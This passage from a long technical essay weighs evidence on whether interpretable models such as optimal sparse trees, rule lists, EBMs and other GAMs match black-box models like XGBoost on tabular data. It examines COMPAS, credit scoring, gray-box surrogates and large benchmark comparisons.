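They also tested whether noise increases the number of near-optimal models directly, without depending on the analyst's choices. On 12 datasets, they flipped up to 25% of the labels and counted every near-optimal decision tree of depth four, and the number rose on average. For one type of linear regression, which penalises large weights, they proved that adding noise to the inputs directly raises the Rashomon ratio.

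In the interview with Scallan, Rudin says that her group's results show why simple models match complex ones "under very general conditions" when data are noisy. But the limitations section of the 2023 paper says that the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets is "mostly supported by experiments". None of the proofs shows that a readable model will match the best black box on a given tabular dataset. A simpler model is also not always readable. A boosted model with 50 trees is simpler than one with 500, but it is still a black box.

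The argument also depends on the amount of data. In the upper limit on the difference between training error and true error, the variance is always divided by the sample size, n. In the example above, the noise roughly doubles the variance, so about twice as many loans would cancel its effect on the limit. Noise and small samples both favour simple models by raising estimation error. A lender with 200 noisy records has both reasons to keep the model simple, while one with ten million may be able to support a complicated model despite the noise.

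### How to find a good small model

Even when an accurate small tree exists, CART's greedy search may miss it. Hu, Rudin and Seltzer (2019), in *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, wrote a program that searches the whole space of trees for the one that minimises:

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of leaves

λ is the penalty for each leaf. If λ is 0.01, an extra leaf has to reduce the training error by at least one percentage point to be worth adding.

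Trying every tree is impractical. With ten yes-or-no inputs, there are about 5.3 million trees of depth three or less, and about 9 × 10²⁰ of depth four or less. The program instead rules out large groups of trees without checking each one. Suppose λ is 0.01 and the best tree so far has an error of 20% and five leaves, for a score of 0.25. The program then reaches a tree with six leaves, some of which it will keep as they are and others it might split further. The leaves it will keep already misclassify 19% of the loans. Any tree grown from this one will make those same mistakes and have at least six leaves, so its score will be at least 0.19 + 0.06 = 0.25. None of these trees can beat the current best, so the program discards them all.

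The program can also look one leaf ahead. If the kept leaves misclassify only 18.5% of the loans, the six-leaf tree might still be the best, with a score of 0.245. But a larger tree would have at least seven leaves and score at least 0.255, so the program can discard every larger tree and check only the six-leaf tree.

Other limits shorten the search further. With λ at 0.01 and 1,000 loans, no split in the best tree can cover fewer than 20 loans. If several loans have identical inputs but different outcomes, every possible tree gets some of them wrong, and the program can count those mistakes in advance. Hu and colleagues found that this count and the one-leaf look-ahead helped most, and cut the time to reach the best tree by a factor of at least 100. When no candidates are left, the program has proved that no tree has a better score. The proof covers only the training data, so the tree can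 still do worse on new cases.

The better search sometimes adds a lot of accuracy. *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2020) compares 16-leaf trees built by three programs to predict the outcomes of tic-tac-toe games. The trees are 82.4%, 86.9% and 90.9% accurate, so the choice of program alone changes accuracy by more than 8 points. On Monk1, an artificial puzzle, Hu and colleagues found a perfect tree, while an earlier program that could only build trees with all branches equally long reached 91%. Both datasets are free of noise. But across their seven datasets, Hu and colleagues found that the older methods were often optimal or close to it. That limits Rudin's complaint that Breiman blamed trees for the failings of CART, because where CART has already found nearly the best tree of its size, a poor search cannot explain why a forest is more accurate.

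These programs have become faster. The method in *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) trains a boosted-tree model and uses it to guess which parts of the search to skip. In 2025, Rudin wrote that accurate sparse trees take seconds or minutes to find, even on large datasets. In the worst case, though, the running time still grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

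Similar methods exist for scoring systems, which doctors and courts often use because the scores can be worked out by addition alone. RiskSLIM, for example, picks a few inputs and gives each a whole number of points between −10 and 10. One of its models predicts whether someone will be arrested within three years of release from prison. It has five lines, all about age and earlier arrests. A total of −1 means a risk of 11.9%, and a total of 4 means 95.3%.

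### Rearrests and credit scores

The best-known test case is COMPAS, the proprietary tool for predicting rearrest. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) used records from Broward County, Florida, that ProPublica had collected on about 7,200 people. Its program, CORELS, searches for the best rule list much as Hu and colleagues search for trees. It found a list of three rules that predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. For everyone else, the list predicts no arrest.

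On held-out cases, the rule list was right 66.5% of the time and COMPAS 66.0%. COMPAS can require more than 130 inputs, while the list needs only age, sex and prior offences. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported in 2018 that a linear model using only age and the number of previous convictions was also about as accurate as COMPAS.

These results are a strong argument against paying for COMPAS, but they are little evidence about the accuracy gap, since COMPAS is a black box only because its owner keeps it secret. Rudin notes that experts designed it without any standard machine-learning algorithm, and that its documentation suggests it would be interpretable if the company published it. A better test is to compare the rule list with a complicated model trained on the same records, and Angelino and colleagues report that their lists were as accurate as random forests. The optimal tree that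 Hu and colleagues found for these data was 66.9% accurate. About a third of the predictions are wrong with either kind of model, so rearrest is the sort of noisy problem on which Rudin would expect simple and complicated models to be equally accurate.

According to Rudin, interpretable models and black boxes performed equally well on the data from the 2018 Explainable Machine Learning Challenge, which the credit-scoring company FICO (formerly Fair, Isaac) ran with Google and several universities. The organisers told entrants to build a black box that predicts default and then explain it. Rudin's team instead submitted an additive model that needed no separate explanation, and it won the FICO Recognition Prize. Her 2018 paper gives no accuracy figures for the challenge, and she was one of the competitors, so the prize alone is weak evidence, but it agrees with Hoadley's earlier scorecard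 result at the same company.

### Existence is not discovery

Proving that a good simple model probably exists does not help a hospital that cannot find it. Rudin conceded in 2018 that such models "may be hard to find", that building them takes computing time and knowledge of the field, and that many organisations have no analysts with the right training. She also wrote that a black box is much easier to build when the data are clean and complete. She replied that in high-stakes decisions a flawed model costs more than an analyst's time, and that the programs that search for simple models keep improving. This is persuasive for a court system or a large bank. But a small clinic with one part-time analyst may get a more accurate model from a standard random forest, even if a better decision tree exists.

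Rudin accepts that the Rashomon effect may be weaker on problems with little noise. In the 2023 experiments by Semenova and colleagues, clean tabular datasets such as Monk1 had fewer near-optimal trees than noisy ones such as COMPAS and FICO. The argument that a simple model is likely to exist because there are many good models is much weaker for such clean datasets.

An accurate simple model may still exist. Monk1, for example, has a small tree that is 100% accurate. The lamp with ten switches is just as clean, but no small tree predicts it better than chance. The size of the Rashomon set is a poor way to tell these two cases apart, so on a clean table the lender has to search for a simple model and compare its accuracy with a forest's.

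Breiman's comparison partly fits Rudin's division between noisy and clean problems. The forest was only slightly more accurate than a single tree on the noisy diabetes data, and its advantage was much larger on the cleaner letters data. The glass data, the smallest of the ten datasets, are an exception. The forest misclassified more than a fifth of the cases but was still clearly more accurate than the tree.

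## The case that better-designed transparent and gray-box models close the gap

Finding the best small tree doesn't help if every small tree fits the data badly, so some researchers change the form of the model. They think transparent models got their reputation for low accuracy from linear regressions and single trees, and that most of the gap disappears once a transparent model can fit curves and combine inputs. Others use a black box to help build the transparent model, which makes the result a gray box.

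### Curves, then pairs

A GAM adds up one curve per input, so it cannot express an effect that depends on two inputs together. The usual remedy is to add terms for selected pairs:

g(expected outcome) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

The first sum has a curve fⱼ for each input. The second has a term fⱼₖ for each selected pair of inputs. The software draws each of these terms as a heatmap, with one input on each axis and color showing the score. Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani introduced GAMs in the 1980s. A group that included Rich Caruana, later one of the EBM's developers, added terms for automatically selected pairs in 2013.

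Koike (2026), in *BAM*, ran the models below on six public datasets, so we can see what the curves and the pairs each add. The score for the first three datasets is root mean squared error (RMSE), a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large misses, so lower is better. The score for the other three is AUC.

| Dataset (rows) | Linear or logistic regression | EBM, curves only | EBM with pairs | XGBoost |
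|---|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices (20,640) | 0.728 | 0.550 | 0.462 | 0.469 |
| Bike rentals (17,379) | 141.9 | 99.8 | 49.4 | 40.6 |
| White wine quality (4,898) | 0.755 | 0.698 | 0.667 | 0.633 |
| Titanic survival (712) | 0.855 | 0.857 | 0.865 | 0.838 |
| Census income (13,379) | 0.907 | 0.928 | 0.929 | 0.928 |
| Diabetes (70,692) | 0.825 | 0.829 | 0.831 | 0.823 |

The largest change is on the bike data, where the task is to predict hourly rentals. Curves alone remove 42% of the difference between linear regression and XGBoost, and curves with pairs remove 91%. The main reason, plotted in *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026), is that rentals peak at the morning and evening commute on working days but rise to one broad peak around midday on other days. A GAM without pairs has a single curve for the hour, so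 it averages the two patterns and is wrong on both kinds of day.

On the diabetes data, even logistic regression scored slightly above XGBoost, so there was no gap to close. However, Koike ran XGBoost and the EBM at their default settings, and a tuned XGBoost might have done better.

### How an EBM learns its curves

An EBM uses boosting, as XGBoost does, but each tree may look at only one input. *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting* (2021) describes the procedure. In simplified form, with invented figures for the lender, it works like this:

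1. The program sorts each input's values into bins and sets every curve to zero. If 30% of past loans defaulted, the model starts by predicting 30% for everyone.
2. It grows a tiny tree on missed payments alone to predict the current errors. Suppose that 20% of borrowers with no missed payments defaulted, and 45% of the others. The average errors are then −0.10 and +0.15.
3. It multiplies these by a small learning rate, such as 0.04, and adds the results to the curve. The curve is now −0.004 at zero missed payments and +0.006 everywhere else.
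4. It moves on to debt, grows a tree on the errors that remain, and continues through the other inputs. After the last one it returns to missed payments.
5. It stops when predictions for held-out loans no longer improve.

*Hyperparameters*, InterpretML's guide to the EBM software, gives a default of two leaves per tree. The program makes up to 25,000 rounds through the inputs but stops after 100 rounds without improvement, according to InterpretML's reference pages. The R version has a default learning rate of 0.04 and trains the model on 16 different samples of the data by default, according to its manual page, *ebm*.

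The result may contain many thousands of trees, as a black box does. But all the trees for debt depend on debt alone, so the program can add them up into one curve and discard the trees. Trees in a random forest mix several inputs, so they can't be reduced to one curve per input.

Fitting the inputs in turn also affects the shape of their curves. At each step, ordinary boosting picks whichever input reduces the error most. If debt and loan size tend to rise together, it may assign nearly all of their shared effect to one of them. An EBM adjusts the curve for each input by a small step in turn, so it doesn't assign the whole effect to whichever input comes first.

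SelfExplainML's *Explainable Boosting Machines* explains that the program turns to pairs of inputs after it finishes the curves. It keeps the curves and uses a method called FAST to rank the pairs based on the remaining errors. For each pair, FAST makes one cut on each input, which gives four boxes, and estimates how much the error would fall if each box had its own score. The program then boosts small trees on the highest-ranked pairs. This lets an EBM represent the lamp with two switches, which a model made only of curves cannot do.

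### Reading a prediction

To make a prediction, the program finds the bin for each input, looks up its score and adds the scores, as InterpretML's *EBM Internals* describes. A person can do the same from the plots. Suppose the lender's EBM has a constant of −1.0, flat curves at zero for income and loan size, and these other terms:

| Term | Scores | This applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | none −0.7; one +0.1; two +0.6; three or more +1.3 | +0.6 |
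| Debt | up to $20,000 −0.3; $20,000 to $30,000 +0.2; more +0.9 | +0.2 |
| Years in job | under two +0.4; two to five 0; more −0.3 | +0.4 |
| Debt and years in job together | over $20,000 and under two years +0.3; otherwise −0.1 | +0.3 |

The applicant owes $24,000, has missed two payments and has been in the job for a year, which gives a score of −1.0 + 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.5. The logistic function turns that into a 62% chance of default. With no missed payments, the score would be −0.8 and the chance of default 31%. The lender can read the 1.3-point difference in score off the curve for missed payments.

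The effect of debt is harder to read because every pair that includes debt adds another plot to check. If the applicant paid their debt down to $18,000, the debt curve would fall by 0.5 and the pair term by 0.4. The chance of default would drop to 40%, but someone who looked only at the debt curve would expect about 50%.

### When there are too many curves

Because the program visits every input in turn, every input gets a curve, useful or not. A table with 300 inputs produces at least 300 curves. Dahlmann, Greenwell and Dhoble (2023), in *Explainable Boosting Machines with Sparsity*, tried to reduce the number after training. They multiply each finished curve by a weight βⱼ and choose the weights to minimise:

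Σ (outcome − β₀ − Σ βⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ))² + λ Σ βⱼ

The weights cannot be negative, and the penalty λ makes many of them exactly zero, which removes those terms. On records of 1,822 patients with the nerve disease ALS, an EBM had 379 terms (369 curves and ten pairs), which the method cut to 19 with little change in error. On data about who buys caravan insurance, it cut 95 terms to 12, and AUC fell from 0.756 to 0.728.

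Dahlmann and colleagues chose λ using the test data, which they acknowledge is "technically leakage", so the smaller models may lose more accuracy than reported. The ALS model is also less simple than one would expect from the number 19. The method removed the curve for the time since the disease began but kept all ten pairs, each of which includes that input. A doctor would need to combine ten heatmaps to see how it affects the prediction.

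The accuracy of EBMs in recent comparisons may depend on including many pairs of inputs. In 2023 the software selected ten pairs by default. The default that Koike used allows five pairs per input, or up to 65 pairs for the 13 inputs of the bike data. Each pair needs a heatmap and each input needs its own plot, so the model that came close to XGBoost may have needed 78 plots. The software also supports terms with three inputs, but *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) notes that the software's summary of the whole model does not plot them.

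Single plots can be hard to interpret too. Koike argues that an EBM's curves are often too jagged for anyone to sensibly check against domain knowledge. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) warns that an expert may be unable to justify an EBM's explanations using domain knowledge.

How many curves are too many depends on the reader's purpose. A lender explaining one decision can sort the terms by size and look at the largest few, even if the model has hundreds of curves. Someone who has to approve the whole model before the bank uses it must look at every curve, and a few dozen may already be too many.

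### Simpler pieces

Two models from 2026 limit what each piece can look like. BAM, the model that Koike proposes, is a sum of bumps. Each bump depends on two inputs and adds:

height × exp(−d²/2)

Here d is the distance between the case and the bump's center. The bump can be tilted and can have a different width on each side, and a negative height makes it a dip. Each bump starts with a weighted mix of all the inputs, and training gradually sharpens the weights until only two inputs remain. Results depend on the random starting point, so Koike trains the model ten times and keeps the version with the lowest training error.

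A version with three bumps predicts who survived the Titanic. One bump raises the score for women in first class, another lowers it for adults in third class, and a third raises it slightly for women travelling without a spouse or siblings. For one passenger, the bumps add 0.005, −2.012 and 0.097 to a constant of −0.010, which gives about a 13% chance of survival.

With 15 bumps, BAM had an error of 66.0 on the bike data, much better than an EBM without pairwise interactions but clearly worse than an EBM with them or XGBoost. XGBoost also beat BAM on house prices, wine and census income. BAM had a higher AUC than XGBoost on the Titanic data (0.869 against 0.838), but its AUC varied by about 0.04 between test sets. BAM is therefore better evidence that a few simple shapes can match an ordinary GAM than that they can match a black box.

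*FlagGAM* (Zhao and Welsch, 2026) replaces curves with threshold rules. For each numerical input, the program tries cutoffs near the low and high ends and tests whether cases beyond each cutoff have an unusual outcome rate. It keeps at most one low and one high cutoff per input, and a logistic regression then weights each rule. In data on liver patients, one rule flags bilirubin levels of at least 5.94. Of the 62 patients it flagged, 58% had the most advanced stage of disease, compared with 35% overall.

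On six classification datasets, XGBoost beat FlagGAM every time, by between 0.004 and 0.040 in AUC. An EBM without pairwise interactions also beat FlagGAM every time. FlagGAM's advantage is that a missing value triggers no rule. When Zhao and Welsch deleted half of the test entries in three datasets, FlagGAM's average AUC fell by 0.039 and XGBoost's by 0.056. XGBoost still finished slightly ahead, at about 0.830 against 0.825, because it had started higher.

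All of BAM's and FlagGAM's benchmark datasets are public, so a reader can rerun XGBoost and the EBM on them. Neither paper links to code in its main text, and a reader would have to rebuild the new models from the description to check them.

### Learning from a black box's labels

The oldest gray-box method trains a readable model on a black box's predictions. In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* introduced Trepan, which turns a neural network into a decision tree. Trepan addresses a weakness of ordinary decision trees, which have fewer examples to guide each split as they grow. With 270 patients, for example, an average branch has only about 17 after four levels of splits.

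Trepan starts by replacing the outcome of every training case with the network's prediction. If fewer than 1,000 cases reach a branch, it generates enough new ones to have at least 1,000 before choosing a split. For each new case, it draws a random value for each input, based on the training data and the conditions already on that branch, and uses the network to label the case. A split can require, for example, that at least two of three conditions hold. Trepan always expands the branch where the tree and the network disagree on the most cases, and it stops at 15 splits or when nearly every case in each leaf has the same label.

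The table compares Trepan with C4.5, a standard decision-tree program, on held-out cases. Agreement is how often Trepan's tree and the network gave the same answer.

| Dataset (rows) | Network, % correct | C4.5 tree, % correct | Trepan tree, % correct | Agreement, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease (303) | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.8 | 94.1 |
| Votes in Congress (435) | 92.2 | 89.2 | 90.8 | 95.9 |
| DNA promoters (468) | 90.6 | 84.4 | 87.6 | 85.7 |
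| Protein-coding DNA (20,000) | 94.1 | 90.3 | 91.4 | 92.4 |

Trepan closed 80% of the gap on the heart data, about half on the next two datasets and 29% on the largest. One would expect this if the extra labels mainly reduce estimation error, though four datasets are too few to establish a pattern. More flexible splits do not explain the gain, because another program that used the same kind of split but learned directly from the data was less accurate than Trepan on all four.

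This result is weaker evidence about black boxes because the networks for some of these datasets may have been readable already. Craven and Shavlik used cross-validation to choose the size of each network, and one option had no hidden units, which makes the network a logistic regression. The paper describes the algorithm in enough detail for a reader to rebuild it, but doesn't report the size of each network.

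Pintelas and colleagues' 2020 gray box applies the same idea to tables where most rows have no label. Unlike the 2016 version by Sengupta and colleagues, it uses only the labels that the black box assigns with the highest confidence. Pintelas's team tested it on two sets of school grades covering 2,260 students, two financial datasets with 690 and 4,119 rows, and two breast cancer datasets with 116 and 569 rows. They hid between 50% and 90% of the labels. The white boxes were a Bayesian network and a "random tree", and the black boxes were a random forest, a neural network and a support vector machine.

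The gray box usually beat a white box that had labelled the extra rows itself, mostly when 30% or fewer of the labels were visible. With 40% or 50% visible, the two were about equal. Compared with the black boxes, the gray box was clearly worse on the school data, better on one financial dataset, and close on the other three. On the smaller cancer dataset, the gray box gained almost nothing. With 10% of the labels, the black box learned from only about ten labelled patients, and Pintelas and colleagues warn that a poor black box passes its mistakes on to the white box.

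These results are dated. A random tree is normally one member of a forest and is weak by itself, and the comparison included no EBM or boosted trees. The financial and medical data are available, but the paper shows the scores only as box plots, so readers can't calculate the exact gap from it. A later test of surrogates on 90 datasets, covered in the next section, is more conclusive.

### Letting a black box choose the terms

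Researchers can also use a black box to help decide what to put into a transparent model, without using it to label data. Yan (2026) used this approach to predict falls and related injuries among 220,341 people aged 50 or over in Lothian, Scotland, of whom 8,489 had one within a year. The transparent model was a Cox regression, a standard method in medicine that multiplies a baseline risk by a factor for each input.

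The procedure trains a random survival forest, which predicts when an event will happen, and uses SHAP to measure how each input affects the predictions. It then uses these measurements to recommend which inputs to drop, which need a curve and which interact. It recommended dropping 15 of the 59 inputs, adding curves for age, frailty, body mass index and area deprivation, and letting the effect of age vary with frailty, stroke, osteoporosis and one type of drug. The researchers then fitted the Cox model to the real outcomes, so an error in the forest could add a useless term or omit a useful one but could not corrupt the data.

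The C-index, a version of AUC for the timing of events, rose from 0.715 for the baseline Cox model to 0.719, or about four more correctly ordered pairs of patients in every thousand. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement runs from 0.001 to 0.007, so it is probably real but very small. The advice was more useful with all 409 available inputs, where the C-index rose from 0.713 to 0.722 and the number of fitted parameters fell from 423 to 129.

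The study's abstract gives no C-index for the forest itself, so it is unclear from these figures whether there was a gap or how much of it the advice closed. Outsiders cannot freely download the patient records, but they can try the method on the three public datasets where Yan also tested it.

CALM, the method proposed in *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects*, uses XGBoost to find which inputs need more than one curve. It checks how much each input's effect on XGBoost's predictions varies from case to case. If the effect varies a lot, a small tree divides the cases into groups where it is more consistent. An EBM-style program then fits one curve per group to the real outcomes. On the bike data, CALM gives the hour one curve for working days and another for days off. At 8 am, the working-day curve adds 246 rentals and the day-off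 curve subtracts 122. An EBM instead spreads the effect of the hour over a curve and seven heatmaps.

A CALM curve can depend on two other inputs, so the model can express some interactions among three inputs. On artificial data with such an interaction, it explained 99% of the variation in the outcome, compared with 71% for an EBM with pairwise interactions. This partly answers the objection that additive models cannot handle interactions among many inputs.

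The gains on real data were smaller. Across 24 datasets, XGBoost beat an EBM without pairs on 12 of 14 regression tasks but only 5 of 10 classification tasks. Where XGBoost won, CALM closed a median of 37% of the gap between the two for regression and 31% for classification. An EBM with pairs was more accurate than CALM on 11 of the 24 datasets. CALM's code is public, so readers can check these figures or replace XGBoost with another black box, such as one of the pretrained models covered later.

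### Giving a neural network readable parts

XNNTab keeps a neural network in use and tries to make its last step readable. Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *XNNTAB*, train an ordinary network and take the list of numbers, h, that its last hidden layer produces. A sparse autoencoder, which is a second small network, rewrites h as a longer list, s, in which most entries are zero:

s = max(0, Mh + b), and h ≈ Mᵀs

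M is a grid of learned weights and b is a list of learned constants. The network's final layer multiplies h by another grid of weights, W. Replacing h with Mᵀs gives WMᵀs, so the prediction depends on a weighted sum of the entries in s. To give each entry a meaning, a separate program collects the training cases that activate that entry most strongly and looks for a short rule that describes them, such as "unmarried, aged 37 or under, with education below a given level".

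XNNTab was tested on seven datasets, and it did much better than a single tree or a logistic regression on those where the simpler models did badly. On a dataset of hand gestures, its F1 score was 0.634, compared with 0.448 for a tree and 0.638 for XGBoost. XGBoost scored higher than XNNTab on six of the seven datasets, usually by less than 0.02 but by 0.064 on forest cover data. The comparison did not include an EBM, so the results do not show that XNNTab improves on the best transparent models.

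The rules also describe the entries only partially. On the census data, one entry's rule describes women aged 18 or under who work at most 24 hours a week, but it covers 24% of the cases that strongly activate the entry. Other rules in the same list cover up to 82%. Elhadri and colleagues acknowledge that the rules are post hoc and that some entries have none. An average prediction uses about three entries on spam data, 29 on the census data and 115 on forest cover. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Tabular Data*, an earlier version of the work, noted that several of the census rules were redundant.

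The code is public, so a reader can check the accuracy figures and see exactly how each entry contributes to the final sum. But the network computes the entries in a way that the rules do not fully describe. XNNTab is therefore a gray box, although its developers call it "fully interpretable".

### Developers testing their own models

In nearly all of these comparisons, the people who designed a model also chose the datasets, the competing models and the settings. Efron warned Breiman that new methods always look better than old ones, and that warning applies to transparent models as much as to random forests.

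In the EBM's first published results, Nori and colleagues compared it with four other models on five datasets, and it had the best or tied-best AUC on four. On the smallest dataset, with 303 heart patients, its AUC was 0.916, compared with 0.890 for the best black box. But every model ran at its default settings, which favors methods that need little tuning. On the credit card fraud dataset, LightGBM scored just 0.685 while logistic regression scored 0.979, probably because of unsuitable settings rather than a limit of boosted trees.

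Tests by researchers promoting a different model are a more reliable check. Koike, and separately Zhao and Welsch, compared their own models with the EBM and XGBoost on the California house prices. The EBM without pairs had an error of 0.550 in Koike's test and 0.552 in Zhao and Welsch's, while XGBoost had errors of 0.469 and 0.462. Because the two tests agree, the gap between the EBM without pairs and boosted trees is probably real on this dataset. Only Koike also ran the EBM with pairs, and its error of 0.462 equals that of Zhao and Welsch's tuned XGBoost. Zhao and Welsch switched the pairs off in their tests, so the EBM's losses to XGBoost on their six classification datasets may overstate the gap.

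## How large the gap is across many tabular datasets

The accuracy gap on one dataset, such as the California house prices, may not hold on another, so several teams have compared models on dozens or hundreds of datasets. One team found that black-box models won on 69% of datasets, another concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, and a third team's ratings imply that boosted trees beat EBMs about four times in five. These findings seem to conflict mostly because the teams tested different models and scored them differently.

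### Models with at most seven parts

Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2022), in *The Non-Linear Nature of the Cost of Comprehensibility*, used all 90 of the two-outcome datasets then in the Penn Machine Learning Benchmark (PMLB), a public collection of real and simulated tables. Their white-box models were decision trees, logistic regressions and sets of rules from a program called RIPPER. They limited each model to seven leaves, weights or rules because research on short-term memory suggests that people can take in about seven items at once.

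The black boxes were random forests, neural networks with one hidden layer, and support vector machines, which draw a curved boundary between the two outcomes. The team also trained trees, regressions and rule sets without the size limit, and counted any with more than 50 parts as black boxes. For each dataset, they trained every model on 75% of the rows, chose its settings by cross-validation within those rows, and scored it on the remaining 25%.

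The best black box had a higher F1 score than the best white box on 62 of the 90 datasets (69%). On the other 28, a white box with at most seven parts did at least as well. The gap was small on most datasets, but each type of model was far ahead on a few. So a lender who switched from a black box to a white box this small would probably lose little accuracy, but might lose a lot.

Some of these gaps are probably too large, because the researchers picked the best model of each kind by its score on the test set. Suppose every model is really 80% accurate and the test set has 100 cases. Each model's score would then have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points from chance alone. If the scores varied independently, the best of three would average about 83.4%, and the best of six about 85.1%. Real models make many of the same mistakes, so picking the best inflates their scores less than this.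 But the researchers picked from up to six black boxes and three white boxes on each dataset, which favoured the black boxes.

The study did not include boosted trees, which might have raised the black-box scores, or EBMs, which might have raised the transparent ones. But an EBM has a curve for every input, so the limit of seven would have ruled it out on any table with more than seven inputs. The study therefore measures how much accuracy is lost by using very small models, and a lender willing to read 30 plots might lose less.

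### Small models that copy the black box

Goethals and her colleagues also tested gray boxes, which are surrogate models used in place of the black box. For each dataset, they took the black box with the best cross-validation score and trained small models on its predictions for the training data instead of the actual outcomes.

On average, the best surrogate scored slightly higher than the best white box trained on the real outcomes (p = 0.003). The improvement was clear on the datasets where a black box had beaten the white boxes, and there was no significant difference on the rest. The researchers suggest that a black box filters out noise and odd cases before the small model is trained. Relabelling gave the small models cleaner labels but no extra examples, whereas Trepan's trees in the 1990s had gained both.

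Part of this improvement may be luck, because the researchers again kept whichever of five kinds of surrogate did best on the test set. The five were the three original white boxes, Trepan, and RuleFit, a linear model that uses short rules as some of its inputs. In the example above, choosing from five models instead of three adds about 1.3 points to the winning score even if none is better than the others. The remaining gaps looked much like the original ones, small on most datasets and very large on a few. Trepan had closed most of the gap on one dataset, but copying a black box closed only a little of it across these 90.

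### Which datasets have a large gap

The researchers then looked for properties of a dataset that go with a large gap. They ran a regression across the 90 datasets, with the gap as the outcome, and five properties were statistically significant:

- Two of them measure how badly a straight boundary separates the two outcomes. The worse it does, the larger the gap.
- The number of inputs needed to determine the outcome went with a smaller gap.
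- So did the share of the data that is irrelevant to the outcome, which is a measure of noise.
- The last property is the error rate of a rule that copies the outcome of the most similar known case. A high rate goes with lower scores for both kinds of model, so its effect on the gap depends on which kind suffers more.

The result for straight boundaries is what one would expect from the lamp example. The result for noise supports Rudin's view that black boxes have little advantage on noisy problems. Noise lowered the scores of black boxes more than those of interpretable models, perhaps because the black boxes fitted some of the noise.

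The paper's practical advice does not fit this finding. Goethals and her colleagues recommend starting with a white box, and adding a black box if the data are both noisy and complex and a small gain in accuracy is worth the loss of transparency. Their regression supports trying a black box on complex data, but gives reason to expect less from it when the data are noisy. In *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?*, an INSEAD Knowledge article describing the study for managers, they wrote instead that simple white boxes tend to work well on noisy data, which matches the regression.

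### Two versions of "69%"

The same article seems to reverse the main result. In the journal paper, black boxes outperformed white boxes on 68.89% of the datasets, but in INSEAD Knowledge the researchers wrote that a white box "could be used without sacrificing accuracy" for almost 70% of them.

Both statements can be true if the second counts a small loss of accuracy as no loss. White boxes matched or beat the black boxes on 28 datasets (31%). To reach almost 70%, the researchers would also have to count about 34 datasets on which the black box won narrowly. That is plausible, since most of the gaps were small. But the article gives no cutoff for a negligible loss, and the two percentages are oddly close, so someone may have reversed the figure by mistake. The journal's version is safer to cite, as long as the size of the gaps is also reported.

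### GAMs against stronger black boxes

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, tested stronger models of both kinds. They compared seven types of GAM with seven other common models on 20 datasets, ten with a yes-or-no outcome and ten with a numerical one. According to *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026), the seven other models were linear or logistic regression, decision trees, and five black boxes: random forests, XGBoost, CatBoost (another boosted-tree program) and two kinds of neural network. Kruschel's team tuned every model with cross-validation, which took 68,500 runs.

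Kruschel and colleagues concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between accuracy and interpretability on tabular data. This is a modest claim, because a strict trade-off would mean that every step towards transparency reduces accuracy, and a few datasets on which a GAM matches XGBoost are enough to refute that. Black boxes could still be more accurate on average. Kruschel and colleagues also judged how readable the models' plots were, and according to Billa and colleagues, the best compromises among the GAMs were the EBM and IGANN, a model that builds its curves with a neural network. No other GAM beat either of them on both accuracy and readability. Mathias Kraus, who led IGANN's development, co-wrote the comparison, so it is not a fully independent test of that model.

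Twenty datasets is a small sample. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) covers 430, drawn from 143 published papers that tested a GAM and a neural network on the same real data. Neither kind of model was consistently better on the most common measures. Neural networks tended to do better on datasets that were larger or had more inputs, though their advantage has narrowed over time.

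The review covers more datasets than any of the other comparisons, but it is less controlled. Researchers tuned their models differently in each paper, and many did not report the size of the network. Where a paper tested several networks or several GAMs, Doohan and colleagues recorded the best one, so a team that tried ten networks and one GAM would have given the networks more chances to score well. The review also left out boosted trees such as XGBoost, which are often the strongest black boxes on tabular data. It is good evidence that an ordinary neural network is not reliably better than a GAM, but it does not show whether a GAM can match XGBoost.

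Dimitriadis and colleagues tested their own model, CoGA²M, on TALENT, a benchmark of 300 tabular datasets. CoGA²M is a generalized additive model (GAM) with a term for every pair of inputs. It finished in the top third of about 30 models, with accuracy similar to that of LightGBM, XGBoost and CatBoost. A version with only single-input terms did worse on every dataset they tried, while adding three-input terms brought no significant improvement in early experiments. This weakens the objection that GAMs fail because they cannot combine many inputs, at least for the kinds of tables found in benchmarks.

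CoGA²M is much harder to read than a typical EBM because it does not limit the number of feature pairs. A training penalty shrinks the least useful terms, but someone approving the whole model might still have to read hundreds of heatmaps. CoGA²M's results show that an additive model can compete with boosted trees, but it is doubtful whether a model with that many terms should count as transparent.

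They also ran a test that most benchmarks omit. For 40 datasets with numerical outcomes, they removed a connected region from the middle of the data, using a search program to look for regions that would make the task hard. They then trained the models on the rest and tested them on the missing region. Both models became less accurate, but CoGA²M's performance dropped by less than LightGBM's (p = 0.006). Smooth curves can continue across a gap in the data, whereas a tree model's output stays flat there. A lender might face a similar problem if it began lending to people whose combination of income and debt was absent from its records. Benchmarks that split the rows at random never test this, so they may overstate what the lender would gain from boosted trees.

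### Which transparent model to enter

The gap depends as much on the best transparent model as on the best black box, so the choice of transparent models to test matters. Billa and colleagues compared only transparent models, on 137 PMLB datasets with numerical outcomes and 79 with yes-or-no outcomes. They left out PMLB's simulated datasets because many come from exact physics equations, which would favour some models. They tested nine methods on the numerical outcomes and seven on the yes-or-no outcomes, and some methods were used for both. They tuned each method separately on each dataset, in more than 700,000 training runs.

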